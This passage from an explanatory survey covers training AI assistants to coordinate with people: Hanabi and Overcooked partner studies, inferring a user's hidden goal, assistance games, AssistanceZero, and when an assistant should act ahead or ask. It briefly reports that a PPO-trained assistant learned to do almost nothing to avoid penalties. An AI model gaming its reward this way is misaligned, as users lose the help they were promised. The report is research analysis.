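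Hu and colleagues used this idea at three stages and called the result piKL3. They generated 250,000 games at various settings of λ and trained models to imitate the play in them, which gave them simulated players ranging from average to very strong. They then trained the assistant as a best response to these players, with a small bonus for moves people commonly make, so that it would choose the familiar move when two were about equally good. During play, they also ran a short search to catch blunders in positions that training hadn't covered.

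Fifty-six volunteers tested piKL3 and a plain best response to the clone. Each also played with a human expert they didn't know. The table gives average scores, excluding two volunteers who were new to the game.

| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
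| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Both agents did better with strangers than human experts did, although two experts who followed the same community's conventions did far better than everyone else. The difference between the agents' results with strangers was well within the margin of error. When Hu and colleagues had experts play repeatedly with each agent, the average score was 22.2 with piKL3 and 21.2 with the plain best response (p = 0.097), and 32% of games were perfect against 23% (p = 0.058). These results favor piKL3, as expected, but they are weak support for a method that needed 500 graphics processors for 42 hours just to generate its training games. There is better evidence that a plain best response works quite well when the clone has learned from 240,000 games.

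### When there is little data

Few tasks have 240,000 recorded games to learn from. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) tried to learn from a few dozen. They wanted one model that would work in many Overcooked kitchens, and nobody could hand-pick features to suit them all, so the network needed the full game state as input.

With plain cloning, two copies of the clone never delivered a soup in any of the five test kitchens, even though the clone's prediction loss looked fine. The game runs fast, and about 55% of the player's actions were "wait", so the clone could get a low loss mostly by predicting a lot of waiting.

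A neural network normally starts with random parameters, which amounts to assuming that people act more or less at random until the data show otherwise. Yang and colleagues start by assuming that people are trying to do the task well. They train a self-play agent across a very large set of kitchens, then use its parameters as the starting point for cloning. Because this agent can already make soup, the network only has to learn from the recorded games where people fall short, for instance by being slow.

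Clones made this way could make soup, and they scored much closer to the player they imitated. Their prediction loss was almost the same as that of the clones that never finished a soup. A low loss on recorded play is therefore a poor reason to trust a user model, and it's worth testing the model in actual play before training anything against it.

Assistants trained on the improved clones had the best scores in almost all the test kitchens, sometimes by slim margins. An assistant trained on the plain clone did worse than one trained by self-play, so a bad enough human model is worse than none. Yang and colleagues did all of this with a simulated human, whose parameters they had fitted partly to real data. They hoped the results would carry over to people but did not test this.

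### Training for strangers without human data

Other researchers asked whether the recordings were needed. If the problem with self-play is that an agent trains only with itself, training it with a wider variety of artificial partners might be enough.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) goes after arbitrary conventions. "Zero-shot" means that the partners have never practised together. The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so the rules would be the same if somebody relabelled them all. In other-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself whose colours have been shuffled. It maximizes the average of

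V(σ, f(σ))

over the possible relabellings f. Suppose the agent picks up the habit, mentioned earlier, of hinting "red" for a playable newest card. Its shuffled partner uses some other colour for this in four games out of five, and the convention fails. A hint about the card's number survives the shuffling, so the agent learns to rely on signals of that kind. The resulting agents worked better with unfamiliar AI partners and with humans.

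The designer has to tell the algorithm which relabellings leave the game unchanged. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding these symmetries in a new task is computationally hard. They instead trained a series of agents, each learning to respond to the previous one, and got competitive results without a list of symmetries. Neither method does much to prepare an agent for a slow or inexperienced partner.

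*Fictitious co-play* deals with that directly. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points, so that they would settle on different conventions. They saved each agent at the beginning of training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. That made 96 partners, from the useless to the expert. The assistant then learned to maximize its average score with all of them:

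average over i of V(σ, πᵢ)

The partners stay fixed during this stage, so the assistant has to adapt to them.

The half-trained partners were essential. Paired with a clone of human play, the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries a game, compared with 4.7 for a version trained only with fully trained partners. With a partner acting at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Presumably an agent that has only practised with experts never learns to do the other cook's job.

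In a study with 114 people, Strouse and colleagues found that this assistant scored significantly higher than one trained with a human clone, and that people preferred it. This is weaker evidence against collecting human data than it first looked, because they recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of them to build the clone that trained the rival assistant, whereas Carroll and colleagues had about eight. However, Strouse and colleagues report that their clones were about as good overall as the earlier ones, better in three kitchens and worse in two. The comparison shows that training with varied artificial partners can work better than training with a clone built from a handful of games, but not whether it would work better than training with a good clone.

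Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. In their tests with real people, training on human data was highly effective, especially in a new and more complicated kitchen. They trained a model with an extra input z that represents a player's style, instead of one clone that averages everyone. Drawing a new z for each practice game produces a different partner, including blends of the recorded players. The method also works on games between artificial agents, and it improved the assistant with both kinds of data. So part of the apparent weakness of human data came from using a single clone to represent all the players.

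### Many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran something very close to the test that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained agents purely by self-play, but in a different kitchen each time, drawn from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ of them. The agent maximizes

average over m of V_m(σ, σ)

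where m is the kitchen. A habit like "walk to the third square and turn left" is no use in the next kitchen, whereas keeping out of the partner's way is useful nearly everywhere.

Eighty people played with these agents and several others in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. The many-kitchen agents had never trained in either kitchen, yet they scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play agents that had. This gives some support to the explanation Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely, because variety alone, with no human model, produced a decent partner for people.

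An agent called E3T scored highest. It practises in a single kitchen with a partly random partner and learns to predict what its partner will do. People still rated the agents trained in many kitchens as more adaptive, less frustrating and more enjoyable, and collided with them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to people will sometimes go along with a bad plan and lose points for it. If so, a higher score doesn't always mean a better experience for the user, and a designer has to decide which one to train for. E3T's lead also depends on knowing the kitchen, since it never delivered a soup in 100 unfamiliar ones.

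The obvious next step is to vary both, which Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their assistant maximizes

average over m and i of V_m(σ, πᵢ)

The partners are six self-play agents, each saved at early, middle and late points in training, and all can already play in many kitchens. The assistant also has to predict the next state of the game. That state depends partly on what the partner does, so the assistant can't predict it well without learning something about the partner.

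With 73 participants in the same two kitchens, this assistant scored significantly higher than all five other agents tested, including fictitious co-play and the many-kitchen agent of Jha and colleagues. Participants also found it more adaptive and less frustrating. The comparison did not include E3T, so there is no direct evidence on whether this assistant or E3T does better in a kitchen that E3T was trained in.

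The assistant predicted people's movements better than chance, despite training only with artificial partners. It also responded to signs of its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, one pot already holds two onions and a nearer pot holds one. With a well-trained partner, the assistant drops its onion in the nearer pot and relies on the partner to bring the last one. With a weak partner, it tends to walk to the fuller pot so that at least one soup gets started. When people played, its internal estimate of their skill loosely matched the Overcooked experience they reported.

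*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also trains an agent without human partners, using a variety of deliberately imperfect artificial partners instead. Forty people played 60-second games in five kitchens, and the agent coordinated well with them too, although scores were generally lower with people than with other AI agents.

### Does a user model still earn its cost?

The answer depends on whether the question is about the effort of modelling the user or of recording people. The case for modelling has become stronger. E3T and the assistant of Zhang and colleagues both learn to predict their partner, and each had the highest score in a different one of these human studies. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, their assistant did clearly worse with unfamiliar AI partners.

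The need for recordings of human play is less clear. For a first game of Overcooked with a stranger, artificial partners and varied kitchens are now enough to produce an assistant that people like working with, and they avoid the expense and privacy problems of collecting human data. But neither Jha and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included an assistant trained on human data. Liang and colleagues ran the most recent study here that compared the two sources of training data in tests with real people, and the results favoured human data. The newer methods may well have closed the gap, but none of these studies has tested this.

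Recordings of human play probably matter more where people rely on conventions that an agent could not work out from the rules. Hu and colleagues report that Hanabi agents trained without human data score about 16 out of 25 with a clone of human players, while their own two agents score around 23. The comparison favours the plain best response, which had trained with that same clone. Still, seven points is a large gap, and it makes sense because practice with artificial partners can prepare an agent for many possible conventions but can't teach it which ones a particular community uses.

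All of these experiments also model people in general. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues played a single game of 200 steps with each agent, which leaves little time for anyone's personal habits to matter. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of humans got better at Overcooked from one game to the next as they worked out shared strategies, while scores for humans paired with an AI stayed flat. An assistant that works with the same person every day could easily record her habits, and a model of one user might help it more than a model of the average player, though these studies don't test that.

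For a new task, it seems sensible to train the assistant with varied artificial partners first, then test it with a clone trained on whatever human data is available, provided the clone can do the task. Collecting thousands of recordings makes sense once those tests, or trials with real users, show failures that more varied partners don't fix.

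## Helping when the user's goal is hidden

In Overcooked, both cooks know that the aim is to serve soup, but most assistants start out knowing less about the user's goal. Someone who opens a kitchen cupboard could be making any of several dishes, and an assistant that fetches the wrong ingredients may be worse than having no assistant. The assistant has to infer the person's goal from their actions, and often has to start helping before it is sure.

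### The hidden-goal decision process

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes this problem as a *hidden-goal Markov decision process*. At the start of each episode, the user picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, from a finite list and keeps it until the episode ends. The assistant knows the list and has an initial probability for each goal. It sees the state of the task and every move the user makes, but not the user's goal. The two take turns, and the assistant can pass.

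For each goal g, the user has a policy π(u | s, g), the probability that she makes move u in state s. The policy doesn't have to be a good one. Rewards are measured from her point of view, so the assistant aims to increase the total reward she receives in reaching her goal.

An assistant that doesn't know the user's goal faces a special case of a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't see part of the state. Here the goal is the only hidden part, and it stays the same throughout the episode. If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary single-agent decision process.

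### Inferring the goal from the user's moves

After each move, the assistant multiplies the probability of every goal by the chance that a user with that goal would have made the move. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

b′(g) = b(g) · π(u | s, g) / Σₕ b(h) · π(u | s, h)

where h runs over all the goals on the list.

Suppose a user is equally likely to be building a cart or a trolley. She picks up a part that she would choose with probability 0.8 if she were building a cart and 0.3 if she were building a trolley. Multiplying each by the prior probability of 0.5 gives 0.40 and 0.15, so the probability of the cart rises to 0.40/0.55, or 0.73. A second move with the same likelihoods raises it to 0.88, and a third to 0.95. If the second move instead has a likelihood of 0.2 under the cart and 0.7 under the trolley, the probability of the cart drops to 0.43.

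With enough recorded episodes, the assistant could get these likelihoods by counting how often the user made each move for each goal. A new assistant has nothing to count. Fern and colleagues therefore start from the assumption that people mostly do what works. They compute Q(s, u, g), the total reward the user can expect if she makes move u and then acts optimally without help, and set

π(u | s, g) ∝ exp(K · Q(s, u, g))

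This is a *Boltzmann*, or noisily rational, user model. When K is zero, the user moves at random, and as K grows she almost always makes the best move. In between, she makes small mistakes fairly often and large ones rarely. The likelihoods in the example fit K = 1 if she is choosing between two moves and picking up the part saves her 1.4 minutes when building a cart but wastes 0.85 minutes when building a trolley.

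The assistant then corrects this model as it watches her. It treats the initial policy as a set of imaginary observations, say ten. If the policy gives a move a probability of 0.8, that counts as having seen her make the move eight times out of ten. If she then makes a different move ten times in a row in the same situation, the estimate for the first move falls to 8 out of 20, or 0.4.

### Why the best help is hard to compute

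The assistant must also choose how to act on its belief about the user's goal. An action can be worth taking partly because of what the user's response will reveal, so an exact planner has to consider every sequence of actions and responses. Fern and colleagues prove that this planning problem is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

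This is true even when every action has a completely predictable effect, although predictable effects generally make POMDPs easier. The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance task. The user and the assistant take turns setting variables to true or false. The user sets hers at random, which makes the task uncertain even though the effects of actions are predictable. Her hidden goal is one of many conditions on the variables, and the pair scores only if that condition holds at the end. To be certain of scoring, the assistant needs a plan that satisfies every condition whatever values she picks, and deciding whether such a plan exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

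A real user is unlikely to behave like the one in the puzzle, whose moves reveal nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues therefore define a narrower problem, the *helper-action Markov decision process*. For each move the user can make, the assistant has a matching helper action, such as opening the door she is about to walk through. The user is competent on her own and always accepts help that suits her goal. The assistant earns a reward of 1 when she accepts its help, and there is no penalty for a wrong offer.

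Finding the exact optimum can still be PSPACE-complete if the environment is random, but a short-sighted rule does nearly as well. The assistant tracks which goals are consistent with the user's actions so far. It then offers the help that suits the largest share of those goals, weighted by their initial probabilities, without looking further ahead.

The rule works because each refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the offer suited goals holding at least half of it, her refusal rules those goals out. If the offer suited less than half, her actual move must also suit less than half, because the assistant picked the offer with the largest share. With 200 equally likely goals, the assistant can make at most seven wrong offers in an episode. In some tasks, any assistant averages at least half the theoretical maximum number of wrong offers, so a cleverer rule couldn't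 improve on this one by much.

The guarantee depends on wrong offers being free, which is rarely true of suggestions that interrupt the user.

### Doors, recipes and folders

For their experiments, Fern and colleagues used a more general rule that can handle actions with different costs. Let Q_g(s, a) be the value of the assistant's action a if the goal is g and the assistant knows this from the next step onwards. The assistant averages over its belief,

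Q(b, a) = Σ_g b(g) · Q_g(s, a)

and takes the action with the highest average.

Twelve graduate students tried the assistant in two simple games. In one, the user crosses a grid of 49 squares to collect something, such as wood or gold. She has to open a door before each step, and the assistant can open one for her. In the other, she cooks one of eight recipes while the assistant fetches, mixes or heats ingredients. It isn't allowed to pour them into the bowl, because nobody can undo that.

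The better version of the assistant cut the user's actions by 55% in the door game and 64% in the kitchen. Opening doors at random would have cut them by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut them by 78%. The kitchen result is encouraging because the guarantee for the short-sighted rule doesn't apply there, since the user can't ignore the assistant.

These savings are relative to the number of actions a perfect player would need alone, so they may have been larger relative to real people playing unaided. Fewer actions don't necessarily mean less time or less annoyance, though. Looking a few moves ahead raised the saving in the door game from 54% to 62% with simulated users, but took over 80 times as much computation. In the kitchen it made almost no difference.

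The third test used 810 recorded requests to open or save files in a hierarchy of 226 folders. An existing program suggested three folders and took the user to the first, after which she needed an average of 1.37 clicks to reach the right one. Unlike that program, Fern and colleagues' assistant updated its suggestions after each click and considered every folder, not only those the user had opened before and the folders above them. With both changes, a simulated user needed 1.23 clicks. That is only about 10% fewer than with the existing program, but the standard Windows dialogue took 2.6 clicks, so the existing program had already achieved most of the possible reduction.

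### Helping towards several goals at once

When someone steers a robot arm with joysticks, the robot can add movements of its own. Many such systems pick the most likely goal, then blend the user's commands with help towards it. They give more help as they become more confident about the goal, so they do little while the goals are about equally likely. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) instead applies the averaging rule above, with costs in place of rewards.

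Suppose a cup stands ahead and to the left of the robot's hand, and a canteen ahead and to the right. The table gives the seconds until the user has what she wants.

| Robot's next move | If she wants the cup | If she wants the canteen | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Go forward | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Turn towards the cup | 7 | 12 | 9.5 |

Going forward is best even though the robot has no information about which object the user wants. Turning left is better only once the probability that she wants the cup exceeds 0.8.

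*Hindsight optimisation* gets its name from planning as though the goal will be known one step from now. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), a longer treatment of the method, points out that this assumption is the best case, so the estimated cost is never higher than the true one. A robot that plans this way also never acts just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues don't consider this a serious loss, because someone holding a joystick keeps supplying information anyway, and users would probably find it frustrating if the robot kept testing them.

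The robot updates its belief about the user's goal only from her joystick commands. If it also treated the movement of its hand as evidence, it could move towards the cup because the cup seemed likely, take that movement as a sign that she wants the cup, and become more and more confident in its own guess.

Ten people with experience in robotics used both systems to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. With hindsight optimisation, they were significantly faster (p = 0.006) and gave fewer commands (p = 0.021). Yet they leaned towards the blending system, averaging 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), where 4 meant no preference. That difference wasn't significant, but several participants complained about losing control, and one disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

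The method also assumes that the user steers as if she had no help. But some participants learned that the robot would head for all the objects by itself, and gave only enough input to nudge it towards the right one.

### When the user knows the assistant is learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) allows the user to take into account that the assistant doesn't know her goal. In an *assistance game*, the user and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the user knows the parameters θ that determine it. Both know the prior probability of each θ. The user does better when the assistant understands what she wants, so she has a reason to choose actions that make her goal clear, even if they are slightly less efficient in themselves.

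*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to solve these games with exponentially less computation and without assuming that the user is perfectly rational. In the larger games this made solvable, the simulated user chose moves that taught the robot her goal, and the robot achieved a higher reward for her by interpreting them as teaching.

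A Boltzmann model leaves out this kind of teaching. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that this omission can leave the user powerless. In their example, a user and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes, A or B. Two blocks are stacked, and it is the user's turn. If she wants A, her only good move is to put a block at the side. If she wants B, putting it at the side or on top is equally good.

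Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for A. She puts a block at the side. Under the Boltzmann model, a highly rational user who wants A always does this, and one who wants B does it half the time. The probability of A therefore rises to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

and the robot goes on to build B. Putting the block on top would only have confirmed B. So if she wants A, nothing she can do will stop the robot from building the wrong shape, and assuming that she is even more rational doesn't help. This happens whenever the starting probability of A is below one third.

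Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having the robot expect the user to teach it. A user who wanted B and knew that the robot was trying to work out her goal would put her block on top, which leaves no doubt. The side move would then reliably indicate A, and the robot would build the right shape every time.

But if she isn't teaching, and she wants B and picks the side by chance, this robot wrongly builds A. When users never teach and want B three times in four, it builds the right shape 62.5% of the time. The Boltzmann robot always builds B, so it is right 75% of the time. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves a similar general result for common-payoff games: a robot that takes moves at face value does better with a user who teaches than a robot that expects teaching does with a user who doesn't.

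Lazarski and Fisac reply that their robot at least leaves the user in control, since she can always get A by putting her block at the side. That seems right for someone who works with the robot every day and learns how it interprets her, but it is less convincing for someone who uses it only once.

The user and the assistant can also learn a code from experience. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which the user's preference may change every round and the assistant sees only the user's action and the reward. Its algorithms guarantee that the average reward approaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

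Learning is also slow. Halving the remaining shortfall takes about sixteen times as many rounds, or four times as many if the user and assistant start with a shared codebook. More importantly, the guarantee requires the user to follow a prescribed algorithm too, so we can infer little from it about an ordinary person.

### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had only solved assistance games with about twenty possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A user and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and only the user can see the plan. They gain 1 point for each block that either of them places or removes correctly, and lose 1 for each mistake.

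The first attempt used PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the assistant with a fixed model of the user. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so the clearest way to improve its reward was to stop placing them.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by searching through possible moves. Like AlphaZero's, its neural network suggests actions and estimates future reward. The network also predicts the user's next action and the probability that each location in the finished house will hold each of ten block types. The search uses these predictions to simulate what would happen after each possible move. Because the network predicts each location separately, it doesn't have to list whole houses.

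With a simulated user, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the user's actions from 200 to 158. The best PPO assistant built 7% and reduced them to 191.

The assistant's performance depended heavily on which simulated user it trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated users. Two had learned to build as efficiently as possible, one of them with some randomness to approximate the Boltzmann model. These two predicted real people's actions very badly, and the assistants trained with them did worst. Clones trained on 18 recorded sessions with five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with piKL, the mix of cloning and search that Hu and colleagues used for Hanabi, which built at about the same speed as people.

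Sixteen people then built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with an assistant trained to imitate the expert. Everyone had a practice round first, and the order of the four conditions varied.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

With AssistanceZero, people placed and removed significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). Participants particularly liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the user removed one block, it often removed the other extra blocks.

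The comparison with imitation is a little unfair, because the imitation-trained assistant had only nine recorded sessions of the expert to learn from. AssistanceZero also solves only the assistant's side of the game, since the simulated user's policy stays fixed during training and she can't develop new ways of teaching as the assistant improves. Even so, the result is good evidence that an assistant can be useful when there are far too many goals to list.

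### Goals expressed in words

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way, with messages as the moves. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that doesn't use this training. It has a language model write down several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. The scores serve as an approximate belief about what the user means.

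REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how good its action would be after each answer. It asks a question only if the expected result, after subtracting a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting immediately. On a set of household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, its estimates often showed no advantage to asking. All the users were simulated by other language-model prompts, so the method still needs to be tested with people.

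### When the goal list or the user model is wrong

The belief update compares only the goals on the list. Suppose the user is building a sledge, which isn't on the list, and each of her moves has a likelihood of 0.3 if the goal is the cart and 0.1 if it is the trolley. Neither goal explains her behaviour well, but after three moves the assistant gives the cart a probability of 96%.

One precaution is to add "none of these" to the list of possible goals. Suppose the assistant initially gives this option a 5% probability and assumes that, if it is true, she chooses at random between two moves each time. After five such moves, its probability has risen to 57%, higher than the cart's, and the assistant has a reason to hold back. Fern and colleagues did something similar with folders by reserving some probability for ones the user had never opened. They acknowledge that their method can't discover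 new goals by itself.

A language model can propose goals that no designer thought of, but it can also miss the right one. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave language models part of a user's goals and asked them to name the full set. In the best reported result, a Qwen model identified 75% of the hidden goals. Models could also name many of the individual goals and still often get the full set wrong. *MindZero* (2026) warns of large penalties when an assistant helping someone assemble coloured blocks commits early to the wrong goal and later has to change course.

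The assistant's list of possible goals may be complete while its assumptions about how the user acts are wrong. Suppose the assistant uses likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.3, but the user is careless and the true figures are 0.55 and 0.45. After two moves, the assistant is 88% confident that the cart is the goal, when the evidence supports only 60%.

Habits cause a similar error. Some students in the door game always took the same route, whatever the assistant did. The belief update treats every step as new evidence, even though the later steps mostly follow from the first. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a clone with a memory of earlier moves predicted people better than one that looked only at the current state.

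Without such a memory, a designer can choose a lower K, so that each move shifts the belief less. This guards against overconfidence from either cause, but the belief takes longer to settle.

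## When to act ahead and when to wait

Before acting on a guess about the user's next move, an assistant has to decide whether it is confident enough. The confidence it needs depends on how much a right guess would help the user and how much trouble a wrong one would cause.

Suppose that acting early saves b if the prediction is right and costs c if it is wrong, both compared with waiting. If the prediction is right with probability p, acting early gains on average

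p · b − (1 − p) · c

This is positive when

p > c / (b + c)

In the workshop, fetching the welder early saved up to twenty seconds if the user brought the body and lost ten if she brought an axle. The threshold is 10/30, or one third, so the robot should set off for the welder even if she is somewhat more likely to bring something else, unless fetching another tool would save more time on average. The threshold is one half only when b and c are equal.

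### Preparing, asking or going ahead

The threshold is higher for carrying out a step than for preparing it. The robot would save 40 seconds by welding the body on while the user is away if she wanted the body next, but cutting a wrong weld would take six minutes. The threshold for welding is therefore 360/400, or 0.9, compared with one third for fetching the welder.

The robot could also ask her. Say the question takes 15 seconds of her time whatever she answers. If she says yes, the robot welds and the net saving is 25 seconds. If she says no, it waits as before and she loses the 15 seconds.

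| Option | Seconds gained if right | Seconds gained if wrong | Average gain | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | below 0.33 |
| Fetch the welder | 20 | −10 | 30p − 10 | 0.33 to 0.5 |
| Ask, then weld if she agrees | 25 | −15 | 40p − 15 | 0.5 to 0.96 |
| Weld without asking | 40 | −360 | 400p − 360 | above 0.96 |

Welding without asking beats waiting once p passes 0.9, but it doesn't beat asking until p passes 0.96. This result is sensitive to how long the question takes. If asking took 20 seconds instead of 15, it would never be the best option, and the robot should fetch the welder if it is less than about 95% sure and weld otherwise.

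Very high thresholds are also hard to use. If a wrong action does 999 times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant needs a probability of at least 0.999 that the action is right. A designer would need records of several thousand such predictions to check that only one in a thousand fails. This is a good reason to ask the user first or stop at a draft for actions like sending an email to a client, even when the estimated probability seems high enough.

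### The factory robot's arithmetic

Hoffman and Breazeal's anticipatory robot makes this kind of comparison. It measures the options in walking time and estimates the probabilities from counts of the user's past actions.

The bench can be in 1,764 different states, but the robot doesn't have to predict the next one exactly. It only needs to know which of the four tools that state will call for. For each state of the bench, it therefore counts how often each tool was needed next. If a tool was needed n times out of N, its estimated probability is

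(n + 1) / (N + 4)

The extra 1 for each tool gives all four a starting probability of one quarter and keeps any of them from dropping to zero. After the user has followed the floor with the body four times out of four, the welder's probability is 5/8, or 0.625.

The robot can see the bench only while standing there, so it chooses between whole trips. It can fetch a tool and use it, return the tool it is holding, return that tool and fetch another, or wait. Suppose every tool is 10 steps from the bench and from every other tool, and picking up, putting down and using a tool each take one step. The user's turnaround time is h steps. The table gives the number of steps until the robot has used the right tool.

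| Sequence | Cost if the guess is right | Cost if it is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a tool and use it | 22 | 54 | 54 − 32p |
| Return the held tool and come back | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Return the held tool, fetch another and use it | 33 | 65 | 65 − 32p |
| Wait with empty hands | 22 + h | 22 + h | 22 + h |
| Wait with a tool in hand | 1 + h | 33 + h | 33 + h − 32q |

Here p is the probability that the robot fetches the right tool, and q the probability that it is already holding it.

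The total of 54 includes a wasted trip. The robot walks to the tool (10), picks it up (1), walks back (10) and finds that it's the wrong tool for the part on the bench. It returns the tool (10 + 1), crosses to the right one and picks it up (10 + 1), walks back (10) and uses it (1).

With empty hands, fetching early is cheaper than waiting when 54 − 32p is less than 22 + h, which gives

p > 1 − h/32

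The robot needs a probability above 0.75 of being right if the user takes 8 steps to return, and above 0.5 if she takes 16. These thresholds follow from the general rule, since a correct early fetch saves h steps and a wrong one loses 32 − h. Acting ahead is more worthwhile when the user is slow, because there is more time to save and because more of a wasted trip happens while the robot would have been idle anyway.

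The turnaround time also determines how much evidence the robot needs. With a perfectly consistent user, the estimate first exceeds 0.5 after three observations and 0.75 after nine.

As Hoffman and Breazeal note, these formulas hold only if the user gets back before the robot could complete a round trip. For longer absences, they overstate the time lost by waiting. At h = 33, following them would mean fetching a tool that is certain to be wrong. If the user is away for 21 steps or more, a correct fetch saves 21 steps and a wrong one loses 11, so the threshold stays at 11/32, or about 0.34.

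When the robot is holding a tool it no longer needs, it can wait, return the tool, or return it and fetch the next one on the same trip. With h = 16, waiting costs 49 and returning the tool costs 43. Fetching the next tool on the same trip is better than waiting when p exceeds 0.5, but it is better than just returning the tool only when p exceeds 0.69. Returning the tool is useful whichever of the other three is needed next, so the robot can do it on much weaker evidence.

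### Simulated partners

Hoffman and Breazeal first ran the robot with a simulated partner who always brought the body after the floor. The distances in their factory were longer and unequal, and they set h to 250. The robot waited in the first four trials and began fetching the welder in the fifth.

At another point in the task, the robot was holding the rivet gun and the partner always brought a wheel next. Returning the rivet gun became the best choice on the second trial. After eight trials, returning it and also fetching the wrench became better than waiting, but even after 31 trials this was still worse than only returning the rivet gun. The wrench was on the other side of the bench, so even a small chance of error outweighed the saving.

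With a less consistent partner, who brought the body 70% of the time and an axle 30%, the robot waited for 12 trials before it began to fetch the welder. It was right to wait, because each wrong trip wastes time and a few observations can't distinguish a 70% habit from a 50% one. In the version with tools 10 steps away, a robot given the exact 70% figure would act ahead at h = 16 and wait at h = 8.

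The assumed turnaround time had a large effect on when the robot started acting ahead. With the consistent partner again, it did so on these trials:

| Assumed turnaround time | First trial on which the robot fetched the welder early |
|---|---|
| 10 | Not at all, so it behaved like a reactive robot |
| 100 | 16 |
| 250 | 5 |
| 500 | 1 |

On the first trial the robot had no data, so each tool had a probability of one quarter, and setting h to 500 made the robot act on a guess. Working backwards from the other rows suggests that a round trip took about 400 time units. If so, 500 is outside the range where the formulas are valid. Hoffman and Breazeal treat h partly as a way to set how much risk the robot takes, and suggest that a better robot would learn a separate value for each situation.

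### Thirty-two people and ten carts

They then recruited 32 people from the MIT community to build ten carts each in the simulated factory, working with either the anticipatory robot or a reactive one. The reactive robot was a reasonable baseline because it kept each tool after use until the next part showed whether it would need the tool again. Whenever the same tool is needed twice in a row and tools are 10 steps away, this saves up to 42 steps compared with returning the tool immediately.

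The analysis excluded performance data from five people, two because they broke the rules of the experiment and three because of a crash, a logging failure and inattention. That left 14 people with the reactive robot and 13 with the anticipatory one. Participants' best times out of ten were significantly better with the anticipatory robot, at the 98% confidence level. Their average times and times for the tenth cart were also better with it, but only at p < 0.1.

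The best time is a weak measure of the usual benefit. Someone who tries several ways of building a cart will have more varied times, so their best time tends to be better even when their average is the same. Average times are closer to what a user would experience, and the study's evidence on those is suggestive at most.

A pilot run with one experienced, consistent partner gives some idea of the time that could be saved. The time per cart stayed at about 800 frames (27 seconds) with the reactive robot and fell to about 650 (22 seconds) with the anticipatory one.

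The participants were much less consistent, and Hoffman and Breazeal think this is why the average gain was small. Many tried different building orders in the first few carts. Some noticed that the robot had changed its behaviour and varied their own to find out what it was doing. Nobody had told them that the robot learned. The screen also showed an all-time best score that they could reach only with a well-adapted robot, which encouraged people to abandon a strategy that was working.

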